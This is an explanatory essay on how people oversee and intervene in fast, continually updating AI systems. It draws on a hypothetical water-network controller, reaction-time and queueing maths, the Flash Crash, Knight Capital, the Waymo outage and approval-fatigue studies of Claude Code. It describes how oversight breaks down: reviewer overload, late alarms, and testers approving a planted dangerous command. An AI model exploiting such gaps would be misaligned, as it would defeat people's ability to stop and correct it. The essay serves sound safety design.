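# Human intervention in AI systems that act fast and keep learning from live data

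## What it takes for a person to intervene in an automated loop

Human intervention in an AI system means noticing when the system goes wrong, stopping or correcting it, and repairing what it has done. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers have studied the subject for decades under names such as supervisory control and human oversight, mostly for machines whose behaviour stayed the same, like autopilots and factory robots. Some newer AI systems act within seconds on data from sensors and the internet and change while in use, so their behaviour may differ within hours of being tested.

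Intervention capacity is people's practical ability to notice a fault, understand it, stop it in time and restore an acceptable state. It varies in degree and depends on staff, equipment and time as much as on software. A person with an oversight role and a screen to monitor may still have very little of it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that bad design can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

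### The perception-action loop

In a perception-action loop, a system repeatedly takes in data, decides, acts, and takes in the results. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the example of a technician regulating the temperature of an industrial oven. The technician reads the gauge, compares the reading with the target, adjusts the heat, and reads the gauge again. A machine can run the same cycle. Because each action changes the next reading, a good controller corrects its own small errors. But if the gauge is broken, the controller can keep heating an oven that is already far too hot.

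A person who supervises a machine runs a second loop around the machine's own. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene or not, and then watch what follows. Problems start when the machine's loop runs much faster than the person's.

In a hypothetical example, a controller runs a region's water network, setting the pumps, the valves and the dose of disinfectant. It reads 5,000 sensors, along with online weather and news, because a heatwave or a big football match changes how much water people use. It acts once every 2 seconds, or 1,800 times an hour, while three operators watch it from a control room. Every few hours, it uses the latest data to update its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves.

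### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person reviews actions before or while they happen. In the water network as described, the operators are on the loop. To put them in the loop, the utility would have to hold every valve command until an operator approved it.

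Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. A process with a person in the loop produces no output without that person. A process with a person on the loop runs by default, but the person can prevent or change the result. For example, if a valve stays shut when its operator falls asleep, the operator was in the loop, but if it opens anyway, the operator was on the loop at best.

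By this test, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even when the person signs everything without reading it. One person can also hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car changes lanes only if its driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could react.

The older approach ranked systems by their degree of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer does it and decides whether to tell the person anything. Baum and Laux point to the step between levels 5 and 6 in a version of the scale from 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves",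 and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This is only one of the scale's nine steps, but after it the computer acts even if the person doesn't respond.

The idea of the loop came from control engineering. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes a phase of research in which engineers modelled the entire closed loop, including the human operator. "Human in the loop" has since acquired at least three meanings, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to separate fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, which also produced the standard of "meaningful human control", the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies labels or feedback that developers use for further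 training. Someone who rates a model's answers is in the loop in this last sense, but may have no power to stop the system.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, already used the three-way division. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it. That is a sensible precaution for civilian systems too, because assigning a person to supervise a system is little evidence that they can intervene in it.

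Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing* and would drop the loop metaphor for most AI decision systems. They distinguish a control loop, in which instructions travel back to the machinery, from an information loop, in which a person only learns what is going on, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" about a project. Sellers can blur the two and make a product sound safer than it is. *Humanwashing* also argues that most decision systems contain no real loop, because outcomes do not routinely flow back to the source of the data. This objection works better against a tool that scores loan applications than against a pump controller, whose sensors register the effect of its commands. But the distinction between information and control also matters in the water network, where an operator with a live dashboard but no working override has information but no control.

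Current practice is mixed. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) studied the repeating procedures that developers write for AI coding agents and found human approval in 36% of them. The approvals clustered around destructive actions, live production systems, money and anything that reached outside parties. Nearly all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry wanted to start with human approval and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

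### Six conditions

A person in the right position can still fail to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to make a relevant difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues instead write that overseers need to receive, detect and interpret information, and need the capability and feasible options to act. For a fast system that changes things in the physical world, it helps to list time and repair separately, which gives six conditions.

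Suppose that a pressure sensor in one district of the water network fails and reads low, and the controller responds by pumping harder.

1. Someone has to notice. A sign of the fault must reach an operator, who must pick it out from everything else on the screen. One bad reading in 5,000 may not trigger an alarm.
2. They have to understand it. Low pressure could also mean a leak, and a leak calls for a different response from a broken sensor.
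3. They have to decide in time, which here means before a pipe bursts.
4. They need authority. An operator who must first wake a manager does not have it. Gaube and colleagues group permission with skill and willingness, since an operator who fears blame for a false alarm may leave a permitted override alone.
5. They need a means that works. The command must reach the pump, and there must be a fallback, the safe state or manual procedure that takes over when the system stops. Homes and hospitals still need water.
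6. They have to be able to restore an acceptable state: mend the pipe, refill the tanks, and remove whatever the controller learned from the false readings.

Sterz and colleagues allow the overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. But the overseer must have a working way to intervene, so a mere observer does not count, and neither does a person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions.

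A person can intervene only if all six conditions hold, so intervention can be unreliable even when each condition usually holds. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Real failures are rarely independent. An operator who notices a problem late has less time to understand it and decide what to do, and a power cut can disable both the alarm and the override.

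The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains a similar list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

### Losing review, losing the stop and losing the way back

Removing humans from the loop can involve three losses, which need not occur together.

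When a utility stops requiring approval for valve commands, its operators can no longer block a particular bad command before it goes out, but they can still halt the controller a minute later and run the pumps by hand. Every mistake now takes effect before anyone can catch it, so being able to stop the controller quickly and having a good repair plan matter more than before.

A system can also let people review an action beforehand but not stop it once it has begun. An operator might approve a large transfer of water between reservoirs, see the weather forecast change ten minutes later, and find that the transfer has no cancel command.

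Undoing a system's effects is also different from stopping it. If the controller overdoses the disinfectant, a perfect stop button prevents further harm but does nothing about the water people have already drunk. By contrast, if the controller lets a tank run low overnight and nobody is there to stop it, the morning shift can refill the tank, and people in the region may never notice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction for much larger disasters, between the capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI and the capacity to recover afterwards. It cautions that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. The water utility could have this problem on a small scale if the same network cable carries the stop command and the commands for manual pumping.

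People can keep some influence over a system even when nobody reviews its actions as they happen. Baum and Laux describe correction after the fact, in which a person reads the logs each day or week and adjusts the system's future behaviour, and correction in advance, in which a person sets limits before the system acts. For example, a person can decide beforehand how sensitive the brakes should be, even though nobody can veto an emergency stop halfway through. Advance limits suit fast systems well because they don't require a person to react. However, someone has to foresee the situation, and a limit chosen for one version of a controller may fit a later version badly.

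### What "continually updates" can mean

Descriptions of AI systems that "continually update" conflate three processes: receiving fresh inputs while the model stays fixed, adding to a stored memory that the system consults later, and changing the model's weights. Only the last two are continual learning, meaning a lasting change in a system's behaviour after deployment.

Most AI agents today run on fixed weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes agents whose models are updated infrequently, if at all, once in service. Such an agent may search current documents before it answers, so its replies can reflect new information, but it starts from scratch when a problem it handled yesterday recurs. Updating the weights takes training infrastructure, risks erasing older skills, and requires a new round of safety tests each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies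 the loss of certification as the main drawback. Test reports and outside approvals apply to one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment, and do not automatically carry over to a changed model.

Stored memory avoids the retraining and is already widely used. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as the memories the user asked it to save, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Anthropic offers developers agents that learn from every session and keep their memories as files, as described in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. A later feature has the agents review recent events and pick out what is worth storing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026).

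An agent's behavior can change a great deal as its memory grows, even if the model's weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues tested such an agent on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank, with four tries at each. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, and wrote itself a rule from that, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, the rate reached 2.6 times, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory had never solved. An operator who is told that the model hasn't changed therefore can't conclude that the agent will behave as it did before.

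Some deployed systems also change their weights, though this is rarer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the software company Cursor can release a retrained version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers a continual-learning feature in MVTec's software for factory cameras. There is a financial incentive to go further. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compared methods for predicting maintenance needs on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations, and found that continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. That study used recorded data, however, and Cursor's model writes code rather than controlling physical equipment. The water controller combines features that appear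 only separately in these examples.

The three kinds of updating also differ in how people can undo a change. With a fixed model, removing a bad input is enough to stop its influence on later decisions. With stored memory, someone has to find and delete the right entry, and the deletion may not remove everything. Deleting ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, leaves the past chats in place, according to OpenAI's help page. With changed weights, there is usually no single entry to delete. Some methods make the change easy to remove. *WeightRec* (2026), a research technique for recommendation systems, can apply its edits on top of an ordinary trained model and later remove them to restore that model exactly. Without such a method, people need an earlier checkpoint, and they need to know which one came before the fault.

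The changing weights make the controller's behavior harder for the water network's operators to understand. When a pump setting looks strange at noon, the cause may be an unusual reading, or the controller may now respond differently to a reading it handled well earlier that morning.

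## Reaction time: how much happens before a person can act

When the water controller goes wrong, its operators need time to detect the fault and decide what to do, and their command needs time to take effect. In a control room, each of these steps can take minutes. *Establishing metrics and control laws for the learning process*, a study of people balancing a ball on a tilting beam, divides a much shorter delay in a similar way, into the time nerves take to carry signals and the time people need to perceive the error, plan a correction and execute it. Its example uses a total of 250 milliseconds.

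Suppose the operators take 60 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 120 seconds to work out that a sensor has failed and choose to stop the controller. The stop command then takes 30 seconds to reach the pumps and slow them down. The total delay is 210 seconds, and the damage-free way to count what happens in the meantime is:

actions before the stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + time to take effect)

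The controller acts once every 2 seconds, so it takes 105 actions in the 210 seconds before it stops. A better alarm that halves the detection time would prevent 15 of them, and a practised drill that halves the decision time would prevent 30. A controller that acts ten times a second would easily cancel these gains, because it would take 2,100 actions in the same 210 seconds.

The number of actions is only a rough guide to harm. A hundred pump commands may waste a little electricity, while one valve command may flood a street. The formula also leaves out the time an alarm waits while the operator deals with an earlier one.

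### When the fault grows

Some faults set off a feedback loop. When a false low reading makes the water controller pump harder, the extra pressure could open leaks. Those leaks would lower the readings elsewhere, making the controller pump harder still.

If a fault starts at size x₀ and grows at a constant rate a, its size after T seconds is x₀e^(aT). If the network can tolerate a fault of size L, the operators are in time only if their total delay T satisfies:

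T < (1/a) ln(L/x₀)

Suppose the fault doubles every 30 seconds, so its growth rate *a* is about 0.023 per second, and the network can tolerate a fault 100 times its initial size. The operators then have about 199 seconds to act. Their delay of 210 seconds is too long, because by then the fault has doubled seven times and reached 128 times its initial size.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the size of fault the network can tolerate gives the operators only 30 more seconds, while halving the growth rate gives them 199 more. So if designers can make a controller change the pumps more gradually, that may help the operators more than stronger pipes would.

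Faults don't grow exponentially for long, because pumps have a maximum output and tanks run dry. The formula describes the early stage, when intervening does the most good.

### Correcting with old information

If the operators try to steer the network back to normal by hand instead of stopping the system, the delay affects every correction, because each one responds to a situation that has already changed.

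Control engineers study this problem through the delay margin, which is how much delay a feedback system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that the largest achievable margin is infinite for a process that is stable by itself, because it needs no control to stay stable. The problem arises only for processes that are unstable without control.

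The simplest such process grows at rate a, while someone applies a correction proportional to the error they saw T seconds ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Here k is the strength of the correction. This kind of correction, called proportional feedback, can stabilize the process only if aT is below 1. For a fault that doubles every 30 seconds, the delay must be below about 43 seconds.

The bound comes from two competing requirements. The correction must be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed a. But a strong correction to an old error overshoots, and if k is too large, the process swings back and forth with growing force. At the edge of that instability, the swings have a constant size and some frequency ω, which requires k cos(ωT) = a and k sin(ωT) = ω. Dividing the second equation by the first gives:

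tan(ωT)/(ωT) = 1/(aT)

For the slowest swings, with ωT between 0 and π/2, the left side is always greater than 1, so a solution exists only if aT is below 1. The usable values of k then lie between a and a/cos(ωT). With a delay of 20 seconds, k can be between 1 and 2.8 times the growth rate. With 40 seconds, it must be between 1 and 1.12 times the growth rate, which leaves almost no room for misjudgement. The range disappears at about 43 seconds, and the operators' delay of 210 seconds is nearly five times that limit.

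Stick-balancing experiments show these limits in people. *To react or not to react?* (2014) studied a virtual stick that falls as if through a thick liquid, so its tilt grows during the person's response delay much as the fault does in the equation above. A delay that is short relative to the time the stick takes to fall only makes the swings larger.

According to *Virtual stick balancing*, a person with delay τ who responds to both the angle and the speed of the fall cannot balance an ordinary stick shorter than (3/4)gτ², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The limit is about 46 centimetres for a delay of a quarter of a second, and 1.8 metres for half a second. This means that the growth rate times the delay, aT, must be below about 1.4. The limit is above 1 because the speed of the fall gives some information about where the stick will be next.

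How well a person can control a system also depends on what they watch. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) reports that balancing a stick while looking at a low point on it was much harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at its tip. Control room operators could have a similar problem if their main display shows a quantity that barely changes until the fault is large.

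Prediction can relax the bound. An operator who knows how the fault grows, and remembers which commands they have already sent, can estimate the present state from an old reading and base the correction on that estimate. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* expresses this mathematically by adding a weighted record of the commands the controller issued during the delay. With a perfect model of the process, such a controller can in theory cope with any delay. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared simulations with and without this compensation against people balancing a 90-centimetre stick, six of whom had practised for many days and 25 for only one. Both kinds of simulated controller needed an internal model of the task.

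In practice, a small error in the estimate grows along with the fault and would become 128 times larger over 210 seconds. The operators' mental model of the network also includes the controller, which changes its weights every few hours. Prediction of this kind doesn't help with the first response, since nobody can start correcting a fault before detecting it.

### How fast drivers take over

The best measurements of human delay come from cars that drive themselves and then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each time was measured from the warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The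 longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. On average, drivers holding a device such as a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers who had already done one takeover were 1.00 second faster. Smaller sets of studies suggested that drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an audible warning than to a purely visual one, and that drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do. These effects are large relative to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and designers can control some of them. However, almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

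Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, including an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles from four manufacturers. Each manufacturer's average takeover time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But some drivers take far longer than average, so a car that allowed only the average time would not give many drivers enough time.

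The studies in the review recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' notice. Liang and colleagues calculated that this typically leaves 6 seconds beyond an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers need that margin because takeover time is measured only until they first deliberately steer or brake, when the car may still be in danger. But drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

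Faster takeovers aren't necessarily safer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covered 51 studies and found that takeover alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter times. But shorter times were also associated with harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. This is only a correlation, and a dangerous situation could cause both the quick reaction and the crash. The two meta-analyses also disagree about urgency. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, whereas the newer analysis linked urgent requests to 36.7% longer times. The effect probably depends a lot on how each experiment defined urgency, so it would be unwise to apply a single figure to a different system.

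For a control room, 2.72 seconds is an optimistic reaction time. A driver is already behind the wheel and has only a few possible responses, mainly braking and steering. A water operator may have to tell a leak from a broken sensor, and after hours of watching a quiet screen may first need to work out what the controller has been doing. If operators could start to respond as quickly as drivers, the controller would take only one or two actions first, but the same response time would be slow in financial markets.

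### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. Their findings are on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, and a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints their summary.

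The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, start selling contracts they have just bought. The price falls about 3% in four minutes. |
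| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases are only about 200. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near normal prices. |

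The fund's program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster, creating a feedback loop between different firms' programs. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same fund took more than five hours, with people doing some of the trading by hand and algorithms that took account of price and time.

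The steep fall began at 2:41. A person with the water operators' 210-second delay would have acted at 2:44:30, after most of the 3% fall but before the worst 15 seconds. If they had taken one more minute to notice, they would have acted at 2:45:30, after the exchange's software had already paused trading. Those 15 seconds were too short for anyone to see them begin and intervene before they ended.

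It would also have been hard to single out one program as the cause. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the transactions of every E-mini account on that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The trouble came from how the trading programs affected one another, so an engineer supervising one of them might have seen it behave as it did on any other day.

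### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The accident at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, involved only that firm's software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a routine software update left old code running on one server. The code was part of a router that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using the code in 2003. In 2005 it moved the function that signalled to the code when an order was complete, and didn't retest the code.

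From 27 July 2012, Knight installed a new program on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. The new program reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so certain orders would now activate that old code on the missed server.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began emailing staff an error message that named the old code. They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

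When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders without counting how many had already gone through. Over the next 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. At that rate, a team with a 210-second delay would let through about 310,000 trades, and a driver's 2.72-second delay would let through about 4,000.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show it, and exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Since the account held trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

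Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because the old code was still on those servers too, and incoming orders now activated it there. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

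By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

Slow detection explains only part of this. Knight had a warning almost 90 minutes before the market opened, and its managers saw the positions at the open. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause and trying repairs. Knight might have lost much less if they had been ready to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards.

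### Limits that machines enforce

Limits set in advance spare people from having to react at machine speed, but only if a machine enforces them. Knight had set itself a $2 million limit. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have tripped within about a second. The SEC's main complaint was that Knight had not connected its limits to anything that could block orders.

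The exchange's software paused trading during the Flash Crash. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it does this when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction.

Nobody can diagnose a market crash in five seconds, but the pause seems to have helped because some sellers held back and more buyers arrived. The timing suggests that prices would otherwise have kept falling, though a single case can't prove it. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, called for more such "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*.

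An automatic limit removes most of the time needed to detect a fault and decide to act, but the stop still takes time to work. In the water network, the fault doubles during the 30 seconds that the pumps need to respond. To keep the fault below 100 times its initial size, the automatic stop has to trip before it exceeds 50 times that size. A lower limit leaves more room for error but causes more false alarms, for example when thousands of people use water at once during half-time in a football match. If the controller halts too often, operators will be tempted to raise the limit or turn it off.

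Limits work best when designers can measure the danger directly and know roughly where it begins. They can miss other kinds of fault:

- The limit may measure the wrong thing. Knight also had a control on the price of its orders, which allowed them to be up to 9.5% away from the market price. It could not catch millions of orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders that started the trouble.
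- The limit may depend on the same faulty data as the controller. If the pressure sensor reads low, a pressure limit that uses this sensor will never trip. The utility would need a second sensor, or a separate limit on pump speed.
- Harm may build up below the limit. A slightly excessive dose of disinfectant could continue for weeks without crossing a line meant to catch sudden overdoses.

Stopping the system must also be safe. A stock exchange can suspend trading for five seconds with little harm, but the water network needs a fallback, such as a fixed pumping schedule, to run while the operators investigate.

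Automatic pauses can also cause trouble when many systems use them at once. During the Flash Crash, trading firms' own software stopped when prices moved too far, so that people could check their data and risks before resuming. Many of these firms then withdrew from the market or offered to buy fewer shares. Some went back to trading by hand, but could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Some shares sold for a penny because so few buyers were left, and others sold for $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

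## Volume: more decisions than people can review

If a second alarm reaches the water network's operators while they are busy with the first, the second has to wait. With enough alarms, this wait can become longer than all the operators' other delays combined.

Suppose the utility puts its operators in the loop for risky commands only. The controller issues 1,800 commands an hour, and software flags 2% of them, or 36 an hour, and holds each one until an operator approves or rejects it. A review takes 4 minutes on average, so three operators can clear 45 an hour. (Reviewing every command would take at least 120 operators.) Their load is the share of this capacity that the work uses up:

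load = arrival rate / (number of reviewers × reviews each can complete per hour)

Here it is 36/45, or 0.8. Flagged commands arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue still forms whenever several come close together. The operators can't carry idle time over from a quiet spell to a busy one.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, calculates the average wait with a standard formula from queueing theory:

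average wait = P / (capacity − arrival rate)

P is the probability that all the reviewers are busy when a new request arrives. For three reviewers at a load of 0.8, it is about 65%. They can handle 9 more requests an hour than arrive, so the average wait is 0.65/9 of an hour, or 4.3 minutes. As the load approaches 1, the gap between capacity and arrivals shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit.

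| Load | Flagged commands per hour | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 | 4.3 minutes |
| 0.9 | 40.5 | 11 minutes |
| 0.95 | 42.75 | 24 minutes |
| 0.99 | 44.55 | 131 minutes |

Going from a load of 0.8 to 0.95 takes only 19% more flagged commands, but makes the wait more than five times as long.

Besanson compares the wait with the time during which people can still undo an action without growing costs. If the wait is longer, even a careful review comes too late. In the water network, even a 4.3-minute wait exceeds the 199 seconds that operators have to catch a fault that doubles every 30 seconds. *SARC* therefore refuses any action that nobody reviews in time. In its example, a purchasing agent holds orders of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and drops them if no manager replies. Refusal is a safe default for a purchase order, but a held valve command may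 be needed to relieve dangerous pressure, so the utility would have to choose a default for each kind of command.

Making the average review shorter doesn't always shorten the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that can either do each task by hand in about an hour or have an AI draft it and spend half an hour checking the draft. In 15% of cases the team misses an error, which later takes an average of 2.3 hours to fix. The AI route is faster on average, at 51 minutes per task, but the occasional long repair delays the tasks waiting behind it. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without. The AI route has the shorter wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

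### When the alarms arrive together

These formulas assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, but in an emergency, one cause can set off hundreds of them. Suppose a storm floods some of the sensors and cuts power to some of the pumps, and the software flags 10% of commands, or 180 an hour. The load is 4, and the backlog grows by 135 commands an hour. After two hours, 270 commands are waiting, and the newest will wait six hours for a review. Once the storm passes, the operators have spare capacity for only 9 extra reviews an hour, so they need 30 hours to clear the backlog. Keeping up with the storm would take at least 13 operators, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

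The storm is also when review matters most, because the controller is dealing with conditions it has rarely met.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and that their requests for confirmation came in "a concentrated spike". A backlog formed, and some of the late replies added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

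Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its main remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively, which should mean fewer requests. The company didn't publish how many requests there were, how many staff were on duty or how long the cars waited, so the load can't be calculated. The queue may not have been the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Remote workers who handle each car as a separate request could answer every request and still leave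 the street jammed.

A stopped taxi is like a refused purchase order in that the system does nothing until a person answers. This is usually a reasonable fallback for a single car, but dozens of stopped cars can block a fire engine. The following summer, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

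Reviewers can also keep a queue short by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational. In their model, a reviewer should check a draft only if its probability of containing an error exceeds

θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay that checking imposes on the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, and so raises the threshold. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. A sensible reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of an error without looking at it. This is a prediction from a model, not an observation of real reviewers, but it means that better motivation alone may not fix poor checking under pressure.

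One defence is to fix the time for review and let the queue grow visibly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in high-risk fields, sets a cap on total review time in each period:

next backlog = max(0, backlog + new work − cap)

In the storm, each hour brings 720 minutes of new work against a cap of 180, so the backlog grows by 540 minutes an hour. The cap doesn't clear the backlog, but it means that nobody has to rush a review and that managers can see the overload and must decide how to deal with it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when work exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. If the water controller acted every 10 seconds during the storm instead of every 2, the load would return to 0.8. The pumps take 30 seconds to respond anyway, so the network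 might lose little from the slower pace.

### What people do with approval prompts

People who use AI coding agents have faced a constant stream of small approval requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer, and until recently it asked before running most of them by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

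A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. When the command appeared early in a session, about 17% of testers caught it, but when it came after 50 or more other requests, only about 5% did.

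The testers had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

The form of an approval request seems to affect how often people reject it. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual requests. Part of the gap probably reflects taste, since there are many reasons to dislike a plan and few to dislike a routine command. Still, it shows that the same people will push back when a decision seems worth their time.

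As users gain experience, many stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. In effect, these users moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the work and intervening when needed (on the loop).

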